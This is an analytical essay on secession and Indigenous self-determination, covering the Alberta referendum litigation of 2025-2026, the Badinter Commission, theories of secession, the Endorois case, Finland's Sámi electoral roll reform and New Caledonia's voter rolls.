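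Alberta's Citizen Initiative Act lets voters force a referendum by petition, but until late 2025 it barred proposals that contravened the constitutional provisions protecting Indigenous and treaty rights. On 5 December 2025, a judge of the province's Court of King's Bench held that a proposed question on independence contravened those provisions. According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, secession would remove Canada as the treaty partner without the First Nations' agreement, and an independent Alberta could not take over the Crown's obligations. Secession would also turn provincial boundaries into international borders across treaty land, where First Nations have a right to hunt and fish.

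The province responded by removing the constitutional test from the Act. The chief electoral officer then approved a petition by a group called Stay Free Alberta. Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced* gives the petition's question as whether the province should "cease to be a part of Canada to become an independent state". The organisers needed about 177,000 signatures and said they had collected almost 302,000.

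Several First Nations challenged the approval, and on 13 May 2026 Justice Shaina Leonard quashed it. She found that officials should not have issued the petition under provincial law and that the government had failed in its duty to consult. A Canadian government must consult Indigenous peoples before making a decision that could harm their rights. It may have to adjust its plans but does not need their agreement, so the duty falls short of free, prior and informed consent. First Peoples Law's *Treaty Obligations and the Alberta Referendum Vote* (2026) refers to an argument by the firm's Bruce McIvor that secession should require consent.

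Leonard's ruling depended heavily on timing. The Act obliged the province to hold a binding referendum once a petition had enough signatures, and then to take steps to implement the result. Consultation after the vote would come too late, because the matter would by then be political, and First Nations would have less influence over it and judges little oversight.

Premier Danielle Smith called the ruling "anti-democratic", and her government appealed in June (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta files appeal on court decision to throw out separatist referendum petition*). An appeal judge, Alice Woolley, expressed concern about Leonard's reading of the amended Act (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta judge concerned about parts of ruling that threw out separatist petition*). Woolley let officials verify the signatures before the case ended, because signers might move or die in the meantime.

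Smith gave her main argument on 24 October, when she confirmed that the appeal would go ahead (Hunt, 2026, *‘We think there were errors made in law’*). She said that a petition merely asks the government to consider a policy question, and that nobody would collect 177,000 signatures if a lawsuit could delay the petition for months or years. Her point about delay has some force, since a duty that arises this early lets opponents stall a petition before anyone has voted, but her description of a petition is hard to reconcile with an Act that made the referendum binding.

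### The Alberta referendum of October 2026

While the appeal was pending, the government added its own question to a referendum it had already planned for 19 October 2026. Elections Alberta's *Unofficial Results* (2026) gives the choice as whether Alberta should "remain a province of Canada" or its government should "commence the legal process required under the Canadian Constitution" for "a binding provincial referendum on whether or not Alberta should separate from Canada". The order that set the question made the result non-binding, and a vote for the second option supported holding another referendum, not separation itself.

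Lavallee-Koenig's *Alberta referendum official results* (2026) reports an official count of 1,556,316 votes for remaining, or 74.9 per cent, and 520,233 for the second option, on a turnout of 70.4 per cent. Support for independence itself may be lower than the vote for the second option. KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) quotes an Edmonton man who chose that option to send Ottawa a message, although he did not want Alberta to leave. Daveberta's *Six takeaways from Alberta’s Referendum* (2026), using a near-complete unofficial count, found only two electoral districts with a majority for the second option, both below 51 per cent.

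Official results do not record who is Indigenous. The best available count comes from Matthew Wildcat of the University of Alberta, who added up the votes from 60 polling stations on or near the reserves of 35 First Nations. Appel, in *Indigenous communities voted disproportionately in referendum to remain in Canada*, reports Wildcat's totals as 11,004 votes to remain and 324 for the second option, or 97 per cent to 3. Voters at seven stations in Métis settlements chose to remain by 976 to 88. The figures exclude advance votes and those of Indigenous people living elsewhere, who Wildcat thinks cast more than twice as many votes.

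First Nations turnout evidently rose sharply, though no published figure gives it as a percentage. Head Topics' *Indigenous Turnout Surges in Alberta Referendum to Reject Separation* reports that the Globe and Mail found nearly four times as many votes at 61 reserve and Métis polling stations as in the 2023 provincial election. Some stations ran out of ballots. Global News' *High turnout caused referendum delays for some Indigenous voters* reports that voting at Siksika First Nation continued for more than 90 minutes after the scheduled close.

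These votes decided one district. Cardston-Siksika chose to remain by 10,146 to 7,734, and 2,744 of the votes to remain came from the Siksika and Blood Tribe polling stations. But the votes in Wildcat's First Nations count were only about half of one per cent of the provincial total, so near-unanimity on the reserves would not have changed the province's result if other Albertans had favoured separation.

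This explains why the Confederacy of Treaty No. 6 First Nations welcomed the result but denied that taking part meant endorsing the referendum. Rabbit, in *Treaty No. 6 First Nations Welcome Alberta Referendum Result*, reports the Confederacy's position that members voted to protect their treaty rights. They had little choice, because a boycott would have helped the other side win a vote they considered illegitimate.

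Smith promised not to hold another referendum on separation while she is premier, according to Global News' *Danielle Smith calls for unity after separatism rejected in Alberta referendum*. But the opposition leader, Naheed Nenshi, warned that Albertans might have to vote again if the province won its own appeal over the quashed petition.

### Inherited borders and the Badinter Commission

International lawyers mostly stop the regress of peoples inside peoples with *uti possidetis*, the rule that new states keep the borders they inherit. Latin American states used the rule after Spanish rule ended, and African states did much the same in the 1960s. The breakup of Yugoslavia, a federation of six republics, tested it outside decolonisation in 1991.

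The European Community set up an arbitration commission of five constitutional court presidents, chaired by Robert Badinter of France, to advise on the break-up of Yugoslavia. In its first opinion, in November 1991, the commission found that the country was "in the process of dissolution". It could therefore treat the republics as successors to a state that was ceasing to exist, without deciding whether any of them had a right to secede.

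Serbia then asked whether the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia had a right to self-determination. Badinter's commission replied in January 1992 that self-determination could change the borders existing at independence only if the states concerned agreed. It said that the Serbs were entitled to minority rights and that the republics should let individuals choose which ethnic, religious or language community they belonged to. In another opinion that day, the commission held that the boundaries between the republics would become international frontiers.

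The commission supported its opinion by quoting a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice called *uti possidetis* a general principle. The legal scholar Peter Radan has pointed out that the quotation leaves out the Court's reference to the withdrawal of a colonial power. Applying the rule to Yugoslavia was therefore a bigger step than the opinion made it look. It may still have been reasonable, because Bosnia's Serbs, Croats and Muslims were too intermingled for any line to separate them, and offering to redraw the map by ethnic majority would have rewarded whoever drove the most people out.

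The rule did not prevent that. Most Bosnian Serbs boycotted the independence referendum of early 1992, and about 100,000 people died in the war that followed. In Croatia, Serb forces expelled Croats from the land they seized in 1991, and most of the Serbs there fled when the Croatian army retook it in 1995. The promised minority rights did little for anyone while the fighting lasted. But outside powers refused to recognise the conquests as new borders, which limited what an army could gain by expelling people.

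*Uti possidetis* also requires someone to choose which internal borders count. Badinter's commission chose those of the Yugoslav republics, so the rule did not help Kosovo, a province of Serbia, in 1992. When Kosovo declared independence in 2008, it claimed its provincial border, and Serbs in its north wanted to stay with Serbia. Under the same rule, an independent Quebec would keep the Crees and an independent Alberta would keep the First Nations, although Indigenous peoples lived in both places long before the borders existed. The rule would not have helped much in the Jura, because the canton, districts and communes all had boundaries that someone could call inherited.

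### Beran's recursive right

The philosopher Harry Beran accepts the regress and tries to make it safe. In *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984), he argued that a state built on the consent of free people must let a group leave if most people in its territory want to. Any group inside that territory may then vote in the same way. Beran thought the right should stop in practice where a state could justify a refusal, and he listed conditions that might justify one:

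- The group is too small to carry out the basic duties of a state.
- It refuses to let its own subgroups leave.
- It wants to exploit or oppress a subgroup that cannot leave.
- Its departure would create an enclave inside the existing state.
- Its land is culturally, economically or militarily essential to that state.
- Its land holds a disproportionate share of that state's economic resources.

The Jura votes come close to this scheme and show its main attraction. Nobody had to settle in advance whether the Jurassians were one people, because those who disagreed could vote themselves out. On Beran's view, a Quebec government that insisted on keeping the Crees in 1995 would have had no right to leave Canada, since it would have denied them the right it claimed for itself.

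The last two conditions remove much of the right that the theory grants. Quebec could have refused the Crees because of the large hydroelectric dams on their land, and Canada could refuse Alberta because of its oil. A people then has a right to choose only if others can do without the land it lives on. The enclave condition limits First Nations just as much, because their reserves are scattered across Alberta and could not easily stay in Canada if the province left. To protect them, Beran would have to rely on his ban on oppressing people who cannot leave.

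In Yugoslavia, letting each district's majority decide which state it joined would have created a worse problem, because an armed group could win a district by expelling the people who would vote against it. Swiss courts could annul a vote over campaign funding, but no court in eastern Bosnia in 1992 could have stopped an expulsion or kept the voter roll accurate.

### Buchanan's remedial theory

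In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Allen Buchanan stops the regress by allowing unilateral secession only as a remedy for serious injustice, such as massive human rights violations, unjust annexation, or a state's persistent breach of an autonomy agreement with the group. A subgroup needs its own grievance and cannot rely on the larger group's, so the regress ends at the first group that its government treats decently.

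Under this test, neither Quebec nor Alberta has a right to leave unilaterally. Some First Nations might have a stronger claim than the province around them, because Canadian governments have broken treaty promises to them for more than a century. That ordering seems right, and a rule based only on votes or inherited borders would not produce it. In Yugoslavia, the Kosovo Albanians would have had a stronger claim than the Slovenes, who had suffered much less and left first.

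But the theory depends on a judge of injustice whom both sides accept, and Yugoslavia had none. Croatia's Serbs feared a repeat of the Croatian fascist regime's massacres in the Second World War. Under a remedial test, they had to wait for new injustice, or persuade outsiders that it had already begun, before acting on that fear.

The theory also offers little to people who simply want a different government. The northern Jura had real complaints about Bern, but nothing close to oppression, so it could leave only because Bern agreed. Buchanan has no objection to secession by agreement, which worked in Switzerland but could harm the Crees in Canada. Ottawa and Quebec could negotiate a border that leaves the Crees in an independent Quebec, and a theory of when a group may leave without permission would not by itself give the Crees a veto.

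## The Endorois, the Sámi and deciding who is Indigenous

In the disputes over Quebec and Alberta, nobody doubted that the Crees and the First Nations were Indigenous. But many governments in Africa and Asia deny that any Indigenous peoples live in their territory. A community there that wants the rights in the UN's 2007 declaration on Indigenous peoples must first show that the declaration covers it, and the declaration does not define who is Indigenous.

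The drafters deliberately left out a definition of "Indigenous". Indigenous delegates took part in the talks for more than twenty years and argued that governments had used official definitions to reduce the number of people they owed anything to. Erica-Irene Daes, the Greek jurist who chaired the UN working group where the drafting began, concluded in 1996 that no precise definition could fit every region of the world. African governments feared that any ethnic group could use an undefined term against the state, and in late 2006 they persuaded the General Assembly to postpone its vote. They eventually accepted a preamble recognising that the situation of Indigenous peoples varies between regions, along with stronger protection for state territory in Article 46, although Kenya still abstained from the vote.

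Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, comes closest to a legal definition. Under Article 1 of this 1989 treaty, a people is indigenous if it descends from those who lived in a region when it was conquered or colonised or when the present borders were drawn, and if it keeps some or all of its own institutions. The article also covers "tribal" peoples, who are set apart by their social conditions and by their customs or special legal status, regardless of who arrived first. Self-identification is "a fundamental criterion". The treaty's use of the word "peoples" has no implications for rights under international law, a proviso that kept self-determination out of the treaty. Only about two dozen states have ratified it, and Kenya and Finland have not.

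Lawyers also use a working description by José Martínez Cobo, who led a UN study of Indigenous populations in the 1970s and early 1980s. In his account, Indigenous peoples have historical continuity with the societies that lived on their land before invasion or colonisation. They consider themselves distinct from the society around them, do not dominate it, and are determined to pass on their territory and identity to their descendants. He thought a person was Indigenous if they identified as Indigenous and the group accepted them.

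Self-identification therefore happens at two levels, when a group calls itself Indigenous and when a person claims to belong to the group. Article 33 of the 2007 declaration lets the group decide the person's claim, because it gives Indigenous peoples the right to determine their own membership according to their customs and traditions. Nobody has a similar right to decide whether the group is Indigenous, so in practice a government or a court decides. Article 33 also doesn't solve Jennings's problem, because a people needs members before it can decide who its members are.

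### The Endorois decision

Corruption Watch's *Endorois* (2022) puts the Endorois, herders who had lived for centuries around Lake Bogoria in Kenya's Rift Valley, at about 60,000 people. In the 1970s the Kenyan government took their land for a wildlife reserve, evicting them from their pastures, salt licks and shrines. In 1986 it paid 170 families about £30 each. A Kenyan court rejected the Endorois' claim in 2002, reasoning that people gained no special right to a natural resource by being born near it. The next year, as ReliefWeb recounts, two organisations took the case to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which had earlier decided the Katanga case.

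Kenya denied that the Endorois were a distinct people. It argued that they were a clan of the Tugen, who belong to the larger Kalenjin group, and that the complainants had to prove otherwise. It also claimed that joining modern society had weakened whatever had made the Endorois distinct.

The commission rejected this in *Centre for Minority Rights Development (Kenya) and Minority Rights Group International* (2009). It used four features that its own expert group had identified:

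- The group occupies and uses a specific territory.
- It chooses to keep its culture distinct.
- It identifies itself as a distinct community, and others recognise it as one.
- It has experienced subjugation, dispossession, exclusion or discrimination.

None of these features requires a group to have arrived first. That makes sense in Africa, where almost everyone's ancestors were there before the Europeans, and where African governments have often carried out the worst dispossession since independence. But the last feature ties a group's status to how badly others have treated it. The commissioners looked mainly at the Endorois' religious and cultural ties to the lake, and held that a community does not stop being distinct because some of its members live differently. Kenya's argument about clans also proved little, since a group can be part of a larger people and still have its own land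 and customs.

According to JURIST's *Africa rights commission rules Kenya illegally evicted indigenous people* (2010), the commission found that Kenya had violated six articles of the African Charter, including those on the rights to religion, property and culture, and on the rights of peoples to their natural resources and to development. The complainants did not rely on the Charter's article on self-determination, so the commissioners never had to consider Kenya's territorial integrity. By asking for their land, the Endorois did much better on paper than the people of Southern Cameroons, whom the commissioners told in the same year that self-government depended on the rest of the country.

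According to ESCR-Net, the commission recommended that Kenya recognise the Endorois' ownership of their land and return it, pay them compensation, and give them royalties and jobs from the reserve. Kenya had three months to report on its progress. The African Union adopted the decision on 2 February 2010, according to Claridge's *Landmark ruling provides major victory to Kenya's indigenous Endorois*.

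Kenya carried out the easier parts of the African Commission's decision. It registered the community's welfare council and let people use the lake for ceremonies and grazing. In 2011, however, UNESCO listed the lake as part of a World Heritage Site on Kenya's nomination, without the Endorois' consent. The government set up a task force on the Commission's decision in 2014, but its mandate did not require it to consult the Endorois. More than a decade after the decision, they still had no title to the land.

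The Ogiek, hunter-gatherers and beekeepers in Kenya's Mau Forest, obtained a binding judgment from the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in May 2017. Kenya had ordered them to leave the forest in 2009, supposedly to protect it. The court found that the Ogiek were Indigenous and that the forest had been damaged mainly by other settlers and by the government's decisions to log it and give parts of it away. It held that a group within a state can have the rights of a people under the African Charter as long as it does not challenge the state's sovereignty or territory without its consent. In 2022 the court ordered Kenya to pay about 158 million shillings (roughly $1.3 million) and to give the Ogiek collective title to their land. Kenyan forces again evicted hundreds of Ogiek from the forest in November 2023.

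### Whether consent is a veto

The Endorois decision also held that Kenya must obtain the community's free, prior and informed consent to any project with a major impact on its territory. This means that the community agrees without pressure, before the project is approved, and knowing the likely effects.

The 2007 declaration is stricter about some measures than others. Article 10 forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 requires consent before anyone stores hazardous materials on their land. For new laws and for projects such as mines, Articles 19 and 32 require a state to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Governments usually read this as a duty to try to get consent. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples, thought there was no general veto, but that a significant direct impact on a people's life or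 land created a strong presumption against going ahead without its agreement.

Finland recently wrote the weaker version into law for the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Finland's constitution gives the Sámi self-government over their language and culture in the country's far north, which they exercise through the 21-member Sámi Parliament in the village of Inari. The parliament distributes public money for Sámi language and culture and represents the Sámi abroad, but on most other matters it can only make proposals and negotiate.

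Since August 2025, Finnish authorities have had to negotiate with the Sámi Parliament on measures of special significance to the Sámi, including mining, land use and schooling, with the aim of reaching agreement or obtaining its consent. Finlex's *Laki saamelaiskäräjistä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2025), the text of the new Act, requires them to give early notice, explain their plans in writing and negotiate while the outcome can still change. The Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, in *Valiokunnan mietintö PeVM 4/2025 vp* (2025), stressed that this duty does not give the Sámi Parliament a veto, that officials should not treat it as one in practice, and that they may also have to weigh other people's rights.

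That is a good reason not to give one group a veto over every permit, but it is much weaker where a project would end the group's way of life. Without a right to refuse, the group has to rely on delay, publicity and the courts. Early notice still has some value. In 2024 Finland abolished its adult education grant, which many people had used to learn Sámi languages or train for work in them. *Kun tuki loppui, se näkyi heti meillä* (Uusitalo, 2026) reports that the Sámi Parliament's president, Pirita Näkkäläjärvi, complained that nobody had assessed how this would affect the Sámi. The Sámi Parliament asked for a replacement in June 2026, in its first annual report to Finland's parliament under the new Act.

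### Who may vote for the Sámi Parliament

About 10,000 Sámi live in Finland, and the Sámi Parliament's voter roll for 2023 had 6,060 names. To be on the roll, a person must consider themselves Sámi and meet one of several objective criteria. These criteria changed in 2025, and Faktalavvu's *A Small Guide to the Sámi Definition in Finland* (2018) gives the old ones.

| Criterion | Before August 2025 | Since August 2025 |
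|---|---|---|
| First language was Sámi | The applicant, a parent or a grandparent | The applicant, a parent, a grandparent or a great-grandparent |
| Descent from someone in an old official register as a "mountain, forest or fishing Lapp" | Enough, with no limit on generations | Removed |
| A parent's place on the roll | A parent was, or could have been, on the roll | A parent is or was on the roll for an election held in 2027 or later |

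The Sámi Parliament never accepted the "Lapp" criterion. In an account of the reform, it argues that the old registers recorded how people made a living, not their ethnicity. It feared that people whose only connection was a distant ancestor in a tax book could come to outvote those who live as Sámi. Defenders of the criterion replied that many families had lost their language under pressure to assimilate, so a language test excluded them because of what others had done to their grandparents. Both concerns are reasonable, but no objective test satisfies both, because a test that admits people who lost their ties to the Sámi also admits people who never had any.

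Finland's Supreme Administrative Court made the final decision on individual cases. Before the 2015 election it put 93 people on the electoral roll whom the assembly's election committee and board had refused, according to The Barents Observer's *UN Human Rights Committee*. In most of these cases the judges made an overall assessment, which included how strongly the person felt Sámi, without requiring that any of the objective criteria be met. A person's self-identification thus overrode the group's refusal. The 93 were a small share of the electorate, but their children could then qualify through them.

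Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then president of the Sámi Parliament, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee on behalf of herself, the Sámi people and the parliament. Klemetti Näkkäläjärvi, a former president, and others brought a second case. Such complaints have to rest on individual rights, but the UN Human Rights Committee (2019) used the right of self-determination in Article 1 of the covenant to interpret the minority rights in Article 27. It held that Finland had violated Article 25, on voting and taking part in public affairs, both alone and together with Article 27 as interpreted in this way. The Barents Observer's *UN Committee blasts Finland over electorate ruling for Sami Parliament* quotes the Committee's conclusion that the court had "infringed on the capacity of the Sami people" to determine who is Sámi.

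This reasoning makes an individual right depend on a collective one. If outsiders can decide who may vote, a Sámi person's vote no longer helps produce a decision by the Sámi. The reasoning is persuasive, though it stretches the procedure to cover self-determination, which governments had meant to exclude.

The committee recommended a new law, but its findings do not bind Finnish courts as a judgment would. In *ECLI:FI:KHO:2019:89* (2019), the Supreme Administrative Court refused the assembly board's request to annul one of the 2015 rulings. In 2024 the court ordered the assembly to repeat its 2023 election because the roll had wrongly left people out. The Barents Observer's *Sámi Parliament repeat election started* reports that a court ruling allowed two people to stand in the repeat vote, and that both opposed the planned reform. Of the 29 candidates who answered a broadcaster's questionnaire,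 18 supported the reform and seven opposed it.

### The new law and its losers

Finland's parliament passed the reform by 150 votes to 27 on 19 June 2025, after attempts under three earlier governments failed. According to the Sámi Parliament, Näkkäläjärvi later said at a celebration in Inari that the reform would not have passed without human rights treaties.

The 2027 date in the new criteria matters most because it largely restarts the roll. Voters from the previous election keep their place only if they meet the new criteria, and their children cannot rely on an older entry. Anyone not already on the roll had to apply by the end of September 2026 to vote in 2027. The election committee must confirm the roll by the end of December, and appeals will follow, so the number of people who lose their vote is not yet settled.

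Applicants need evidence of what language their relatives spoke, sometimes a century ago. The government's bill relied mainly on a 1962 survey of Sámi speakers. The Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee called that survey incomplete and wanted officials to consider church records and other documents as well, without demanding conclusive proof. Appeals now go first to a new independent board, which the government appoints on the Sámi Parliament's proposal. The committee insisted that non-lawyers must not form a majority when the board decides. It also removed special limits on further appeals to the Supreme Administrative Court, so the court that caused the dispute keeps a role, although people now need its permission to appeal.

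Critics objected to the law from both sides. Eye on the Arctic's *Sami self-governing reform headed to Finnish Parliament* reports that Finns Party politician Riikka Purra suggested an earlier version was discriminatory, but that Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman disagreed. The Saami Council's *Statement on the Reform of the Sámi Parliament Act* supported a language test but said great-grandparents were too remote to show a living connection with the culture.

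The official reply to people who may lose their vote is that the roll determines only who can vote, not who is Sámi. This is true under the Act but less reliable in practice. The constitutional committee was worried that authorities had sometimes given the roll weight in other matters. In a debate in the Parliament of Finland, one member warned that people removed from the roll would gradually lose their other rights as Sámi.

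The constitutional committee left the voting criteria unchanged mainly because the Sámi Parliament had approved the draft by 15 votes to 3 in November 2022. This was as close as Finland could easily come to letting the Sámi decide. But people whom the election committee had kept off the roll could not vote for the parliament that approved the criteria. The criteria also remain in an ordinary Finnish Act, without the protection of Åland's autonomy law, so Finland can amend them without the Sámi Parliament's consent.

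### Lovelace and the person left out

The same UN committee had earlier sided with an excluded person. Sandra Lovelace grew up on the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick as a registered Maliseet Indian. In 1970 she married a non-Indian man, and under Canada's Indian Act she lost her Indian status and her right to live on the reserve. A Maliseet man who married a non-Indian woman would have kept his status. After her marriage ended, Lovelace wanted to move back to the reserve.

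Canada argued that the rule protected scarce reserve land and followed traditional patterns of descent through men, and that Indigenous people themselves disagreed about changing it. In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the Human Rights Committee did not rule on Lovelace's loss of status itself, because it happened in 1970, before Canada joined the covenant. The Committee considered the continuing effect, which was that she could not live in the only place with a Maliseet community. It reasoned that someone who was born and raised on a reserve, has kept her ties to the community and wants to maintain them normally belongs to the minority, regardless of the statute. It found that keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity, so Canada had violated Article 27. Canada repealed the rule in 1985, though some of its effects on women's descendants lasted until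 2019.

*Lovelace* fits with the Finnish cases better than it first appears to, because in each a state had decided who belonged and a member of the group complained. Since the 1980s, the committee has also held that a restriction on individual members must have an objective justification and be necessary for the survival and welfare of the whole group. A Finn with one ancestor in an eighteenth-century tax register would have a weak case under that test. A person from a reindeer-herding family that stopped speaking Sámi four generations ago but kept herding would have a good case against the new roll.

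The hardest cases are those in which the group's own membership rule is unfair. In 1939 the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, excluded from membership the children of women who married outsiders, but not the children of men who did. Julia Martinez and her daughter sued, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear the claim against the tribe, largely to protect its self-government. Martinez's daughter, who had grown up in the pueblo and spoke its language, therefore had no court outside the tribe to turn to. A right to decide membership means little if outsiders correct every decision, but a person who has lived her whole life in a community should have somewhere to appeal. Finland's appeals board is a reasonable attempt to meet both needs, because Sámi representatives propose its members and judges can still review its decisions.

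### Claims made for advantage

Some groups have claimed Indigenous status because it brings access to UN meetings, stronger claims to land and sometimes money. In the mid-1990s, as white rule in South Africa ended, Afrikaner groups came to the UN's working group on Indigenous populations. Their ancestors had begun arriving from Europe in 1652, and Afrikaner governments had dispossessed the country's earlier inhabitants.

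The Rehoboth Basters of Namibia also went to the UN, and their claim is harder to dismiss. They descend from Khoi women and European settlers. South Africa's apartheid government gave them formal self-rule, which made their claim look like nostalgia for apartheid, but they had governed themselves around the town of Rehoboth since the 1870s. At independence in 1990, the new state took over their communal land. They complained to the Human Rights Committee, which decided in *Diergaardt v. Namibia* (2000) that their tie to the land, though some 125 years old, had not produced a distinctive culture that depended on it. The Committee upheld only a complaint about language, because the government had told officials not to answer the Basters in Afrikaans even when the officials could speak it.

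In Canada, the researcher Darryl Leroux has studied organisations in Quebec and the Maritimes whose members claim to be Métis, often on the basis of one Indigenous ancestor in the seventeenth century. He found that some of the organisations' founders had earlier campaigned against Indigenous hunting and land rights. The Supreme Court of Canada's test for Métis rights, from *R. v. Powley* (2003), helps courts reject such claims because it requires acceptance by a continuing community as well as self-identification and ancestry. But the test is less useful when the community's own status is in dispute. The NunatuKavut Community Council represents about 6,000 people in southern Labrador who say they are Inuit. The federal government agreed in 2019 to negotiate with them, but Canada's national Inuit organisation denies that they are Inuit. That organisation knows things that officials don't,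 but it also has an interest in keeping limited funds and land for its own members.

A group can use the label strategically and still be honest. Moringe Parkipuny, a Maasai politician from Tanzania, spoke at the UN working group in 1989, and the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa brought the case of the Ogoni of Nigeria there in 1992. Oil companies were polluting the Ogoni's land in the Niger Delta while the Nigerian government kept most of the revenue. Both groups already knew who they were without the word "Indigenous", and adopted it because the UN had a forum for Indigenous peoples and none where other groups inside a state could easily be heard. An outsider can't tell from the benefit they gained whether their grievance was real.

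Governments use the label strategically too. China maintains that it has no Indigenous peoples, because it regards them as a product of European colonisation. India holds that its entire population is indigenous. Both voted for the 2007 declaration, which commits a state to little if no group within its borders has a special claim under it.

### Kingsbury's flexible approach

The legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury proposed a way to handle these disputes in *"Indigenous Peoples" in International Law* (1998). He treats the concept as one that people work out in practice through claims and responses, without a fixed definition. He still requires a group to identify itself as a distinct ethnic group, have a long connection with the region, want to keep its identity, and have experienced, or be vulnerable to, severe disruption, dislocation or exploitation. Other features usually count in the group's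 favour but are not strictly necessary, including a non-dominant position in society, close cultural ties to a particular area, and descent from the land's earlier occupants.

Kingsbury's approach explains the Endorois decision well. The commissioners did not need to decide who reached Lake Bogoria first, and Kenya could not win by showing that the Endorois lacked a particular feature. The approach also answers the Chinese argument, because a neighbour can dispossess a people just as a European empire can.

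One objection is that governments cannot know in advance to whom they owe duties. This is a fair criticism of a test with so many optional parts, but a fixed definition would not remove the uncertainty, since Kenya disputed plain facts about the Endorois. A more serious objection is that the essential requirements are too easy to meet. Afrikaners identify as a people, have lived in southern Africa for more than three centuries and want to keep their language. Thousands of them also died in British concentration camps during the war of 1899–1902. A judge could exclude them only by relying on features that Kingsbury made optional, mainly non-dominance and prior occupation. That gives the right answer for 1994, but an Afrikaner group could argue that it is no longer dominant.

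The anthropologist Adam Kuper objects to the category "Indigenous" itself. In *The Return of the Native* (2003), he argued that it revives old ideas about primitive peoples and makes rights depend on descent, which is dangerous wherever politicians divide citizens into natives and newcomers. Kingsbury's approach reduces this danger because it gives less weight to ancestry, but a group that wants its land back still has a strong reason to present itself to judges as traditional. Kenya tried to exploit this by arguing that modern life had made the Endorois less distinct.

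The result of a flexible test also depends heavily on who applies it. The Endorois and the Ogiek could take their arguments to African institutions outside Kenya's control, although Kenya carried out little of what those institutions decided. Asia has no regional human rights court, so a similar group in China or India would have to persuade the same government that rejects its claim.

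## New Caledonia, Western Sahara and who may vote

Finland's dispute over the Sámi electoral roll concerned an assembly that mostly advises. In a vote on independence, whoever draws up the roll can decide whether a new state is created. New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, has worked on this problem since the 1980s and still had deadly riots over it in 2024. In Western Sahara, the United Nations spent most of the 1990s compiling a roll for a vote that never took place.

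France annexed New Caledonia in 1853, sent convicts there and forced the Kanaks, the Indigenous people, onto reserves. Kanaks still made up just over half the population in 1956. A nickel boom then attracted settlers from mainland France and other French territories. In 1972 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to a colleague that mass immigration of French citizens should avert the danger of Indigenous nationalism. By 1983 the Kanak share had fallen to about 43 per cent.

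A vote open to all residents would have rewarded this policy. France nevertheless held a referendum in 1987 that required only three years' residence. The main coalition of independence parties, the FLNKS, boycotted it, and 98 per cent of those who voted chose to stay part of France. After violence killed more than 20 people in 1988, both sides agreed to wait ten years before voting again. The Nouméa Accord of 1998 then extended the wait by up to 20 years. In the meantime New Caledonia would take over most powers of government, and only people with lasting ties to the territory would vote in the final decision. They would include non-Kanaks, because Kanak leaders had accepted in 1983 that other communities rooted there by colonial history could share in the decision.

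### Three voter rolls

The accord and later laws gave New Caledonia three electoral rolls, which Canayer (2026) described for the French Senate in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs*.

| Roll | Used for | Who is on it | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | French, European and municipal elections | Voters registered under the ordinary French rules | about 218,700 in April 2026 |
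| Referendum | Votes on independence | Voters with specified ties to New Caledonia | 185,004 in 2021 |
| Provincial | The three provincial assemblies and the Congress, the territory's legislature | Until May 2026, people settled there before November 1998 and their children | 181,188 in April 2026 |

To join the referendum roll, someone on the general roll had to meet only one of several conditions. The main ones were:

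- They had been eligible to vote in the 1998 referendum on the accord, which required residence since November 1988.
- They had customary civil status, under which Kanak custom governs family matters and inheritance.
- They or a parent had been born in New Caledonia, and their main material and moral interests were there.
- They had lived there continuously for 20 years by the date of the vote, and by the end of 2014 at the latest.
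- They had been born since 1989 and had a parent who was eligible to vote in 1998.

The 2014 deadline meant that nobody who arrived after 1994 could qualify through residence alone.

The provincial roll caused more trouble. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 1999 that anyone could join it after ten years' residence, whenever they had arrived. Critics said this broke the 1998 accord, and in 2007 the French parliament amended the constitution to freeze the roll. After that, a person who had arrived in 1999 could never vote for the Congress, and their children could vote only if the other parent qualified.

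Gosselin (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant régularisation des natifs*, points out that, oddly, some people born in New Caledonia could vote on independence but not for its Congress. The share of general voters missing from the provincial roll rose from 7.5 per cent in 1999 to 19.9 per cent in 2018, partly because officials automatically added many people to the general roll before the first referendum.

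### Gillot and Py

Before the freeze, residents challenged the restricted rolls before two international bodies and lost both times. The complainants in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v. France* (2002) were 21 French citizens whom officials had excluded from the 1998 referendum because they had not lived in New Caledonia continuously for ten years. Most had lived there for three to nine years. Two had been born there but had lived elsewhere in the preceding decade.

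They argued that the ten-year test and the 20-year test for later referendums were too long, and that the rules discriminated by birth, descent and ethnic origin. They also objected to the accord itself, which they saw as a deal between the party of the Kanaks and the party of the Caldoches, the long-settled Europeans, to exclude everyone else, including newcomers from France and people from other Pacific islands. The 1998 roll had excluded 7.67 per cent of general voters.

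France replied that a vote on self-determination should consult the people "concerned", identified by their ties to the territory. It conceded that an electoral roll open only to Kanaks would be unlawful discrimination.

The UN Human Rights Committee could not hear a complaint about self-determination itself, but it used that right to interpret the right to vote, as it later did for the Sámi. It found the voting criteria objective because they measured different kinds of ties. The criteria were also alternatives, so someone who was not born in New Caledonia and had no ancestry there could still qualify through residence. The Committee held the criteria reasonable only if France applied them "strictly and solely" to ballots in a self-determination process. The restrictions did not affect the complainants' votes in French national, European and municipal elections, and 20 of the 21 stood to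 qualify for the later referendums. The Committee therefore found no violation.

The reasoning is persuasive about residence but covers customary status, which in practice only Kanaks have, too briefly. The complaint about a deal also deserved a fuller answer. In 1998, 72 per cent of voters approved the accord, but the roll for that vote already excluded the people whose voting rights the accord would restrict. This was Jennings's problem again, and the two parties solved it by agreeing on the roll before anyone voted.

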